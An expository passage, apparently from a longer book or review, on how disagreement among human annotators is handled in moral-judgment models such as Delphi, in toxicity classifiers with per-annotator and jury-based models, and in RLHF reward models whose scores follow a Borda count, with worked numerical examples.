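ETHICS deliberately uses scenarios that would not divide people, so it leaves out questions such as mercy killing. Scruples, which is based on 32,000 real-life anecdotes, instead trains models to predict how people's judgments would be distributed. This makes it possible to ask how well a model could do with perfect information about people's judgments.

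Suppose a test has three questions, on which people split 95/5, 70/30 and 55/45. A model that always names the majority's answer scores 100% against majority labels. But if we compare it with one randomly chosen person on each question, it matches 95%, 70% and 55% of the time, an average of 73%. In general, if a share *mᵢ* of people give the most common answer to question *i*, a model that gives one answer to each of *n* questions can match at most

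(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *mₙ*) / *n*

of individual answers.

| Split | Model matches majority label | Model matches a random person | Two random people match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 100% | 95% | 90.5% |
| 70/30 | 100% | 70% | 58% |
| 55/45 | 100% | 55% | 50.5% |
| Average | 100% | 73.3% | 66.3% |

No model can score above 73% on this test without knowing who is answering. Varying its answers to reflect the split would lower its score. A model that said "wrong" 70% of the time on the second question would match people 58% of the time, which is as often as they match each other. The table also shows that a model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by giving the majority answer, so higher agreement is little evidence that it understands the question better.

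Dropping contested questions from the test raises the limit. If only the 95/5 question remains, the same model matches 95% of individual answers without having learned anything new. A model can therefore score well on a dataset of clear cases even if it can't identify which questions divide people.

The limit is harder to see with real labels, because they usually come from a few annotators. On the three questions above, a panel of three would find the true majority 99%, 78% and 57% of the time. A model that knew the true majority on every question would score only 78% on average against such labels, and the other 22% would look like the model's mistakes. Small panels also make the limit look higher than it is. When people are evenly split on a question, an average of 75% of the annotators in a panel of three will be in the panel's majority. A developer who took that 75% as the limit would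 expect too much, since no model can match more than half of the public on that question.

Cross-entropy, the measure of mismatch used in training, can distinguish a model that predicts the splits from one that predicts only the majorities. Suppose one model gives the majority answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55, while another gives each of them 0.95. Both score 100% against the true majorities, but their average cross-entropies are 0.50 and 0.84, where lower is better. The second model scores worse because it is almost certain even when nearly half the public disagrees with it.

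### Whose verdict is it?

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. They turned each statement into several prompts to reduce the influence of wording. Delphi's answers gave more weight to personal autonomy than to religion or community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority or purity. The answers agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally, but with no statement that justified harming someone for a greater good.

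Researchers had already found similar priorities among young, liberal and highly educated Americans. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi reflects the kind of people who annotated its data. That seems likely, but the evidence is indirect. None of the datasets included the annotators' politics, so they relied on general surveys of crowdworkers. They also tested a version that Delphi's creators had updated to stop racist and sexist verdicts, and the update may have shifted some of its other answers.

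An early version of Delphi answered "aborting a baby" with "It's murder", but the version that Fraser and colleagues tested answered "It's acceptable". They cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most. The poll asked about law, not morality, but a single verdict on either question has to leave out the views of tens of millions of people.

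Delphi doesn't always match the crowd even when people agree. Fraser and colleagues tested it on 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi rated 11 of them as wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) points to a related case, in which Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sensible health advice but not a moral judgment. Most of the training data came from a collection of rules about everyday social life, which gave the model little basis for separating bad manners and bad ideas from wrongdoing.

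Fraser and colleagues also found contradictions. Delphi rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the claim that such an action may be wrong. It rejected every questionnaire statement in favour of harming someone for a greater good, yet it approved of pulling the switch in the trolley problem. It disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge, and many people likewise accept the switch but not the push. Fraser and colleagues argue that we should expect more consistency from a model than from a person, because a model that answers millions of queries works more like a policy.

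### Description or instruction?

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, meaning that it reports what people think and does not tell anyone how to behave. Talat and colleagues disagree, arguing that a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so a model that produces such judgments tells people what to do, whatever its creators intended.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that the World Values Survey has published people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They said that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority, and that treating majority opinion as correct would need an argument they had not made. This reply defends the idea of a descriptive model better than it defends Delphi, because a survey reports what share of which population holds a view, while Delphi just outputs "It's wrong". An output such as "about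 80% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would be much closer to a survey result.

The researchers also used Delphi's predictions to make choices. In one low-stakes experiment, a language model proposed five next sentences for a story, and a program kept one that Delphi scored highly for moral acceptability. Human raters thought the resulting stories showed more care for others and had better outcomes for the characters.

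**Averaging.** Talat and colleagues' second objection is that a moral view isn't right just because it is the average one. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to its actual weight. People can check a guess about weight with a scale, but they have no comparable way to check a moral judgment. Much of the public once accepted slavery, and prejudice against Roma people is still common in parts of Europe, so a model trained on such judgments could learn to repeat them.

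Jiang and colleagues make the opposite comparison, likening moral judgments to guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. They suggest that combining many judgments might converge on moral truths if there are any, and would still describe the morality that people have constructed if there aren't. But collecting more judgments would not correct a shared prejudice, just as it would not correct a shared misreading.

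The researchers accept that crowds can be prejudiced, and their answer comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed looking for principles in many people's considered judgments, and he later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgments. The researchers tested Delphi by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases overall, and in 6.1% where the identity concerned wealth or class. The overall failure rate fell to 0.2% when the sentences said that people "should have" the right, so some of the original errors may have come from Delphi treating the sentences as claims about how the world is. Training Delphi+ on the extra annotations, many of them about gender and race, reduced the failure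 rate on the original wording to 0.7%.

Scoring Delphi against the Declaration means deciding in advance that some opinions are wrong, however many people hold them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the Declaration excludes the views of anyone who supports slavery. Their position is reasonable, but in taking it they concede much of Talat and colleagues' argument about averages.

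**Contradictory inputs.** Talat and colleagues also argue that diverse judgments are suitable for describing people's morals but not for a system that issues verdicts, because even an ideal version of that system would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions, then revise intuitions and principles together until they fit. Conflicting inputs therefore don't have to produce conflicting outputs. The reply is correct, but it depends on someone doing the revising, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way such moral theories require.

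**Accountability.** If an annotator makes a cruel judgment, we can ask that person to defend it. Delphi's verdict combines the work of thousands of people, none of whom chose it, so someone who objects has nobody to argue with. Talat and colleagues think this matters because societies came to reject slavery and accept gay people through debate. They would prefer developers to build in specific protections, as carmakers fit seat belts, without trying to make the machine understand ethics. Jiang and colleagues agree that humans should decide whether and how to apply a model like theirs, and they suggest future research on explanations that would make its verdicts traceable.

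Seat belts are a good model when the harm is known in advance, but they are less useful as a model for an assistant that answers open-ended questions, because its developers can't list every situation beforehand. Jiang and colleagues use this point to defend learning from examples. But learning which actions people approve of is only part of deciding what to do.

### When 70% call it right

Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do on learning that 70% of annotators believe an action is right and 30% believe it is wrong. They doubt that the numbers tell it anything about how to act. As a warning they cite the Moral Machine, where most people preferred to sacrifice overweight people over athletes. (They also say that people preferred to spare homeless people over executives, which reverses the finding that visitors tended to spare people of higher status.)

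Suppose 70% of people say that the teacher would be right to report the friend who bullies students. The school also has an AI assistant, which has come across messages describing the bullying. Even a perfect prediction of the 70% would not settle whether the assistant should report the bullying too, because the survey asked about a teacher who saw what happened. People who approve of the teacher reporting a friend may not want software to report staff based on their messages.

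Even in the teacher example, the meaning of the 70% figure depends on whether people disagree because of mistakes, different assumptions or different values. If the cause is mistakes, the split can be very strong evidence that the majority is right. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each of 100 people independently has a 60% chance of finding the right one. A 70–30 split then makes the odds about 11 million to one (1.5⁴⁰) that the majority is right. Whichever of the three causes the split, 70% is not the probability that reporting is right.

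The choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Even if the 70% were the probability that reporting is right, reporting would be the better choice only if a wrongful report were less than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a wrongful silence. A wrongful report that could end a career might well be worse than that. But the assistant could also show the messages to someone at the school who handles complaints, an option the survey didn't offer.

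A prediction of approval is still useful. If 99% of people oppose an action, an assistant has good reason to stop and check before doing it. If people are split 55/45, it has reason not to present either answer as obvious. Both uses require knowing the size of the split, which a single verdict leaves out.

### Newer models: what is right and what people do

Newer language models answer moral questions without training on a dedicated collection like the Norm Bank. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests how six of them, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, separate predictions about people from their own decisions. The prompts describe someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime ranges from minor to critical, and the offender from a stranger to a family member. For each case, the researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the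 crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

When asked what is right, the models nearly always favoured reporting, with medians above 90%. When asked what people do, they predicted much less reporting, especially of friends and relatives. In one case, where a person's best friend is burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it would be right to report him but that people don't, because of loyalty. When asked for their own decision, the models gave answers far closer to their answers about what is right than to their predictions of what people do.

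The paper treats this as a possible misalignment, because the models' predictions show a social sensitivity that their decisions lack. But a person who fails to report a violent brother may well think afterwards that reporting him would have been right, and a model has no obvious reason to copy the failure. The finding is more worrying for advice, because someone who asks what to do about a brother needs an answer that takes seriously what they could lose by reporting him. The study also doesn't show whether the models can estimate how divided people are, because it tested predictions of what people do, not of what share would approve.

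### The same verdict for other reasons

Frontier models now match majority labels on clear cases about as often as one could expect. Machidon and colleagues gave several language models 500 short cases adapted from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority label on 88% to 89% of them. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88% of the time, which implies that the panel of three split on about 18% of cases. A typical annotator therefore matched the majority label about 94% of the time, though each annotator's own vote counted toward that majority.

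The researchers had chosen these cases for clarity, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on contested ones. The annotators split on 51 of the 100 everyday dilemmas, so even a model that reproduced every majority label would match only 83% of their individual answers across the 100. Machidon and colleagues compared the models with the majority and did not test whether the models could predict the splits.

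Machidon and colleagues compared reasons, using the same lists of moral principles for people and models. For everyday wrongdoing, the principles chosen by a model and a human annotator had an average overlap of 0.35, compared with 0.42 for two human annotators. For cases about excuses, the figures were 0.24 and 0.27. They conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide systematic differences in moral grounds. On these two measures, though, a model and a person differ only slightly more than two people do. The human–model figures combine frontier models with smaller open ones, so they don't show how close the best models come.

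The gap was wider when annotators had to classify an excuse as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. Two people chose the same category 63% of the time, while a model and a person did so 54% of the time. A model and a person who classify an excuse differently could reach different verdicts on new cases, as could the annotators who rejected the toll-booth driver's excuse for different reasons. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, so they are an uncertain guide to its future answers.

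The frontier models were also more alike than people were. They agreed on 91% of verdicts, and the principles they chose for everyday wrongdoing had an overlap of 0.69. A developer who replaced three human annotators with three of these models would get fewer split votes, but mostly because the models' views vary less.

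## Judging online comments: models that predict each person

Delphi gave one verdict for each action. Most classifiers that websites use to find abusive comments also give one verdict for each comment, because developers train them on majority labels.

People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rate the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time. Some of this disagreement is presumably because "toxic" is a loose word for anything people would rather not see online. But stricter categories don't remove it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators who sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral reached a Fleiss's kappa of only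 0.50.

Majority labels can also contradict each other even when each annotator is consistent, as the pooled answers did in the war study. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out that different people usually label different posts, so two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite labels just because their annotators disagreed about the phrase.

### Training on the split

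The smallest change to the usual method is to train on soft labels. If *q* is the share of annotators who call a comment toxic and *p* is the model's probability, the cross-entropy is the sum of two parts. The first, −[*q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)], depends only on how divided people are, so training can't reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

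which is zero when the model's probability equals the split. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, the first part is 0.67. A model that puts the probability at 65% has a divergence of 0.005, and one that puts it at 95% has a divergence of 0.56.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on soft labels with models trained on majority labels in three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and what an ambiguous photo shows. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no detectable difference to accuracy in the other two tasks. They also brought the models' predictions closer to the human splits in all three. Singh and colleagues put the average reduction in divergence from those splits at 32%, but their published figures are 32% for the photos, 16% for politeness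 and 13% for the sentence pairs, which average about 20%.

None of those tasks involved toxicity, and two of the datasets had at least 50 annotators per item. Most collections of comments have three to five. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found that soft labels made models less confident on items that divided annotators, with little change in how well they predicted the majority. But it warned that so few annotators may not be enough to learn the crowd's split. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) explores getting more from a small panel by asking annotators how confident they are. Suppose two people call a comment toxic with 90% and 60% confidence, and a third calls it harmless with 80% confidence. Averaging their implied probabilities of toxicity gives a soft label of 0.57, instead of the 0.67 from counting votes.

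A soft label still doesn't show which annotators disagreed. In an example from Gordon and colleagues, moderators of a community for gay and transgender people may care more about how gay and transgender readers would judge a comment than about how all annotators split. To estimate those readers' judgments, a developer has to keep each annotator's labels separate.

### A separate output for each annotator

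Davani and colleagues trained one model to predict 18 annotators at once. A shared language model turns each post into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator has a small output layer that turns this list into a probability that the annotator would call the post hateful. Most annotators haven't labelled most posts, so the training program adds up errors only for the labels that exist. Every label adjusts the shared language model, but only an annotator's own labels adjust that annotator's output layer.

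They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, with about three labels each. They combined the 18 predicted answers into a single verdict by vote. They scored the results with F1, which falls when a model misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones, and has a maximum of 100. On the majority's labels, the model scored 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a standard model trained directly on those labels. Eighteen separate models took seven times as long to train. They scored only 53.5, presumably because each learned from just one person's labels.

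The 18 predictions also show when a verdict is doubtful. Davani and colleagues measured their spread by multiplying the share that were "hateful" by the share that weren't, which gives at most 0.25. The spread averaged 0.05 when the verdict matched the majority label and 0.17 when it didn't, so a site could send posts with a wide spread to a human moderator. But the predictions can also be split on a post that people agree about. All the annotators who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" labeled it hateful, but only 44% of the predictions were "hateful". The verdict was wrong, though the spread was wide enough that a moderator would have received the post.

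Davani and colleagues' model scored 63.2 on individual annotators' labels, but they didn't test the standard model on those labels. In June 2026, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan's *Learning Moral Diversity* made that comparison on a more explicitly moral task. It used 35,108 tweets on seven topics and 23 trained annotators, who marked the moral concerns each tweet expressed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each concern, the model predicted whether a given annotator would see the virtue (such as care), the corresponding vice (harm) or neither.

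Ren and colleagues tried two versions of the annotator layer. The simpler one gives each person three numbers, one per answer, and adds them to the scores that the shared model computes from the text. Adding 1 to the score for "harm" multiplies its odds by about 2.7, which would raise a probability of 30% to 54%. The flexible version gives each person 771 numbers, so a person's effect on the scores can vary with the text. In predicting individual labels, the standard model averaged an F1 of 62.6, the simple version 66.8 and the flexible one 72.8. The largest gains were for authority and purity, two of the concerns on which the annotators agreed least.

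The simple version's gain may come more from how often people use each label than from how they read particular tweets. It performed about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced its learned numbers with ones calculated from each annotator's label frequencies. The flexible version's further gain is better evidence that people respond differently to different content.

Yet the flexible version did worst when the researchers wanted one label per tweet. For each tweet, they averaged the probabilities from all 23 outputs and compared the result with pooled labels. The simple version roughly matched a standard model trained on pooled labels, while the flexible version did much worse. Ren and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data. The average annotator had labelled about a seventh of the tweets, and some annotators had no tweets in common, so many outputs were predicting labels for material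 unlike anything their annotator had judged. A site that must either remove a comment or leave it up would therefore need a better way to combine the predictions, perhaps by counting only annotators who have judged similar comments.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues let the person running the classifier choose which annotators' predicted judgments to combine. Their system predicts each annotator's judgment from the comment's text and what it has learned about that annotator and the groups they belong to. A film service similarly predicts what a customer will think of a new film from that customer's past ratings and the ratings of similar customers. The system reaches a verdict in four steps.

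1. The model predicts how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate the comment.
2. The operator describes a jury, usually of 12. Six seats might go to women and six to men, with three of the 12 reserved for Black annotators.
3. The program draws 100 juries at random that fit the description, and averages the predicted ratings within each.
4. It reports the median of the 100 averages. A result of 1 or more means "toxic".

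The operator can also see how many of the 100 juries would have ruled the other way, and the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict. The median protects against an unusual draw of jurors, but it can't correct errors that affect most of them.

The model predicted individuals' ratings much better than a standard classifier did. On the scale from 0 to 4, its average error was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for the classifier. To test whole juries, Gordon and colleagues found 550 comments with ten real ratings each and treated each group of ten raters as a jury. The model's prediction of a jury's average rating was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for a standard classifier, which can't take account of who the jurors are.

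The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to fill the 12 jury seats for an imaginary platform, choosing by gender, race and politics. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time about the comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37% for the rest.

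However, the two sets of verdicts came from different models, so the 13.6% includes the effect of changing the model as well as the jury. Some verdicts would probably have differed even if the moderators had copied the dataset's proportions exactly. To isolate the effect of the jury's makeup, researchers would have to run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the dataset.

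### The jury nobody chose

Suppose members of the group that a comment targets would rate it 1.6 on average, and everyone else would rate it 0.7. If the group has three of the 12 seats, the overall average is 0.93 and the comment stays up. If it has four, the average is exactly 1 and the comment counts as toxic. Nothing about the comment determines which number of seats is right, so the operator has to decide whose reactions matter on the platform, and how much.

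A developer who trains on majority labels makes the same decision without noticing, because the jury is then whoever signed up to label. In the toxicity data, that jury was 74% White. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. Gordon and colleagues' figures support this only in part. The standard classifier's predictions were further off for Black annotators (1.12) than for White ones (0.87), but no worse for Hispanic or Asian annotators than for White ones, and slightly better for women than for men. Which groups a majority label favours evidently depends on the dataset, so there is reason to check each one.

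An openly chosen jury can still be a bad one. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform might use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They propose that platforms publish their juries' composition and let affected people object to it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes jurors on improper grounds. Operators also choose how to combine the jurors' ratings. Because the system averages them, three jurors who rate a comment 4 can outweigh nine who rate it 0, whereas a majority vote among the same 12 would leave the comment up.

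### The limit of a perfect personal model

Even a perfect model of a person is wrong whenever that person departs from their usual answer. Suppose ten people judge a comment, and six of them would usually call it toxic while four usually wouldn't. Each gives their usual answer 86% of the time, as people did on the contested kidney pairs. A model that always predicts "toxic" is right when one of the six answers as usual or one of the four departs from their usual answer:

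0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.572.

So it is right about 57% of the time. A model that knows each person's usual answer is right 86% of the time.

| People give their usual answer | Always predict the majority's usual answer | Perfect model of each person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 60% | 100% |
| 86% | 57% | 86% |
| 70% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In general, if a share *m* of people are in the majority and each gives their usual answer with probability *s*, a perfect personal model improves accuracy by (1 − *m*)(2*s* − 1) over the majority prediction. The gain is zero if everyone agrees (*m* = 1) or answers at random (*s* = 1/2), because there are then no stable differences between people to learn.

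People may be more consistent when judging comments than when judging patients. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), one annotator labelled 500 French comments a second time and matched 97% to 98% of the original labels, which implies that they gave their usual answer nearly 99% of the time. But this was only one person, and the sample included many clear cases as well as contested ones. *ToxiFrench* infers that no toxicity classifier could score above about 90% on its data, because a second annotator agreed with the first on about 90% of comments. That limit applies only if a model has to satisfy both annotators, so a model of the first annotator alone could score higher.

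Better figures are scarce. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reported no known earlier hate speech project that had checked whether annotators agreed with themselves. In October 2026 Shvets, in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, still described such checks as far rarer than comparisons between people. In 2021 Gordon and other colleagues tried to allow for instability by estimating each annotator's stable opinion, a method that *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) summarises. They then scored classifiers against those opinions instead of majority labels. *Jury Learning* reports that accounting for the minority's labels in this way cut a toxicity classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

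### Learning a person from a few labels

Real models have to guess people's usual answers. In the ten-person example, a personal model that guesses these correctly 80% of the time is right about 72% of the time overall, and one that guesses them correctly 60% of the time does no better than always predicting "toxic". A model with too few labels from each person could easily fall below 60%.

Davani and colleagues met this problem when they applied their method to 82 annotators who had marked emotions in Reddit posts. Some had labelled fewer than 100 posts, and some had no examples of a given emotion. The model did better than the standard one on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better on four of six, though the differences were small in both tests. Gordon and colleagues did much better with far less data per person. Most of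 their annotators had rated only about 20 comments, but the system could fill in the gaps from people with similar ratings. This may make people with unusual views look more like other annotators than they are.

An overall accuracy score can hide these failures. If one annotator supplies 5,000 labels and another 100, the first annotator counts 50 times as much. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) therefore scores the model on each person separately and averages the scores. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) models groups of annotators who tend to agree, rather than individuals, which gives each model more labels to learn from but overlooks differences within the group.

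### Stereotypes and privacy

Gordon and colleagues modelled individuals to try to avoid assuming that everyone in a group, such as the "conservative women" given seats on a jury, thinks alike. Their results suggest that this made the predictions more accurate. A version of the model that used only people's group memberships had an average error of 0.81, much closer to the standard classifier's 0.90 than to the full model's 0.61.

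Even that small improvement may not have come from learning about groups. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models on 147,297 labels for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness, given by 2,614 American annotators. Adding an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions somewhat, but adding an identification number improved them far more, and adding both was no better than the number alone. For people the model hadn't seen in training, the demographic details gave almost no benefit. Most of the improvement from these details came from annotators whose combination of them was unique, so the model could use "a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a degree" to identify one person. Gordon and colleagues recorded seven characteristics per person and tested on people who were also in the training data, so their group-only model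 might also have been identifying individuals.

This strengthens the case against predicting a stranger's opinion from demographics. An operator can still reserve jury seats by group, since wanting Black women on a jury doesn't require assuming they will all vote the same way. But the seats have to go to people who have labelled comments, and a platform that wants to represent its own users has to collect labels from them.

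The same finding makes privacy harder to protect. Deleting names and identification numbers isn't enough if a rare combination of characteristics identifies someone. The characteristics most useful for choosing a jury, such as sexual orientation, are also among the most damaging to reveal. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators that others might recover this information, and using differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the effect of any one person's data. But that noise would work against the model's purpose, which is to learn what is distinctive about each person. A leaked model could also expose more than a leaked dataset, because the model predicts what people would say about comments they never read.

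### When carelessness looks like an opinion

A model that learns from every annotator also learns from the careless ones. But carelessness can't explain all the disagreement about comments. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that disagreement averaged 0.30 on posts that mentioned a social group and 0.13 on other posts, whereas people clicking at random would disagree about as much on both. Some of the extra disagreement could still be honest mistakes, since posts about social groups may be harder to judge.

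In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tried to remove noisy labels without removing minority views. Their statistical model uses annotators' backgrounds to separate systematic differences between groups from individual unreliability. On artificial data with known right answers, it recovered those answers better than traditional ways of combining labels. But if real annotators' backgrounds explain as little as Orlikowski and colleagues found, the model could classify someone with a sincere view that is rare in their group as unreliable.

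Asking people the same question twice would expose those who click at random, but not those who are consistently careless. Someone who marks every comment "not toxic" to finish sooner will give the same answers both times, and a personal model will predict those answers perfectly. Their labels look just like those of someone who firmly believes in free speech. A developer could mix in a few direct threats of violence, which even a firm free-speech supporter would probably call toxic, and keep anyone who marks them "not toxic" off the jury.

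## Chat assistants: one reward score from people who disagree

The jury system for online comments kept each annotator's labels separate so that an operator could choose whose judgments to count. Developers of chat assistants usually pool the judgments and train a single model to give each reply one score. They then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. Everyone who uses the assistant gets the result, including people whose own judgments were outweighed.

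### From comparisons to a score

Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out its three steps.

1. Developers take a language model that has learned from large amounts of text and train it further on examples of good replies.
2. This model writes two replies to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score *r*.
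3. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the assistant to raise its scores. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the model it started as.

The reward model relies on the same Bradley-Terry formula that researchers fitted to the kidney choices. When an annotator prefers reply *x* to reply *y*, the mismatch is

−ln σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*t*).

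The reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the reply, so it can't take into account who made each comparison, even if the company knows. The labels may not reflect the annotators' own values even before the reward model is trained on them. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often decide which values the labels should reflect.

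Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one reply to another. The mismatch is smallest when the two scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. As with the 60/40 split over the teacher, we can't tell from this gap whether annotators disagree with each other or individually waver.

The last step can turn this small gap in score into a reply the assistant gives almost every time. If λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting, the assistant that best balances score against penalty multiplies the original odds of the first reply over the second by *e*^(gap/λ). If the two replies start out equally likely, the assistant gives the first one 60% of the time when λ = 1 and 98% of the time when λ = 0.1.

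### Why the scores follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They proved that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count (a reply gets one point for each reply an annotator ranks below it). The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, every pair of replies compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

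Take the question of whether it is ever right for a doctor to help a dying patient end their life. Reply A argues that it is, reply B sets out both sides, and reply C argues that it is always wrong. Suppose 51% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A. A wins each of its pairwise votes by 51 to 49. But the Borda points per annotator are

- A: 2 × 0.51 = 1.02
- B: 1 × 0.51 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.49
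- C: 1 × 0.49 = 0.49

so B comes first. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these comparisons gives about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first reply | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets all three comparisons wrong because no set of scores could fit all three. A is almost level with both B and C, which would require B and C to have similar scores, yet everybody prefers B to C. Training does reproduce each reply's total wins. A's predicted chances of winning add up to 0.33 + 0.69 = 1.02, and B's add up to 0.67 + 0.82 = 1.49. These totals exactly match their Borda points. The best-fitting scores always produce this match, because if a reply's predicted wins fell short of its actual wins, raising its score a little would improve the fit. A reply with more wins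 against the same rivals must have a higher score, so the scores follow the Borda order.

An assistant trained on these scores would learn to give reply B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

### Compromise or defect?

Here B looks like a reasonable compromise. Every annotator ranks it first or second, while 49% rank A last. If all users have to share one reply, a two-point majority is a weak reason to choose the one that nearly half of them like least.

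Now suppose C is a badly written copy of B, and the rankings stay the same. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would have won. Adding C puts B ahead because B gains points by beating it, even though C gives no new information about whether A or B is better. If the developers draw both replies in each comparison at random from a pool, and A and B are equally common, B leads once C makes up more than 2% of the pool. Unlike an election with a fixed list of candidates, an assistant can produce any number of replies, so whoever chooses which ones annotators see has some control over which one wins.

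The compromise is also a defect when the question has a correct answer. If annotators disagree about how quickly a drug takes effect, everyone ranking a vague reply second is not evidence that the reply is accurate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% claim to rank the replies A, C, B, then A wins with 1.02 points, against 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B. If the 49% expect this, their best response is to claim the ranking C, B, A. C then wins, and everyone gets a reply they consider worse than B. Nearly all of the 51% would have to misreport for A to win, so, as with the Moral Machine, the danger is greater on a small panel than among a large pool of strangers.

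### How far can the average fall short?

With only two replies to compare, a Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so it doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose the information lowers the benefit to these customers, who make up 80% of the total, by one point each and raises it for the other 20% by twenty points each. Including it would raise the average benefit by 3.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons would favor leaving it out, so the assistant would learn to omit it.

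Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Asking for ratings instead would recover it in principle, but people can exaggerate their ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss could be. They give each reply a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and assume a user prefers *x* to *y* with probability σ(β(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))). The larger β is, the more consistently people choose what is better for them. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means users could get half the average utility they might have had.

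If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^−β) / (1 − *e*^−β),

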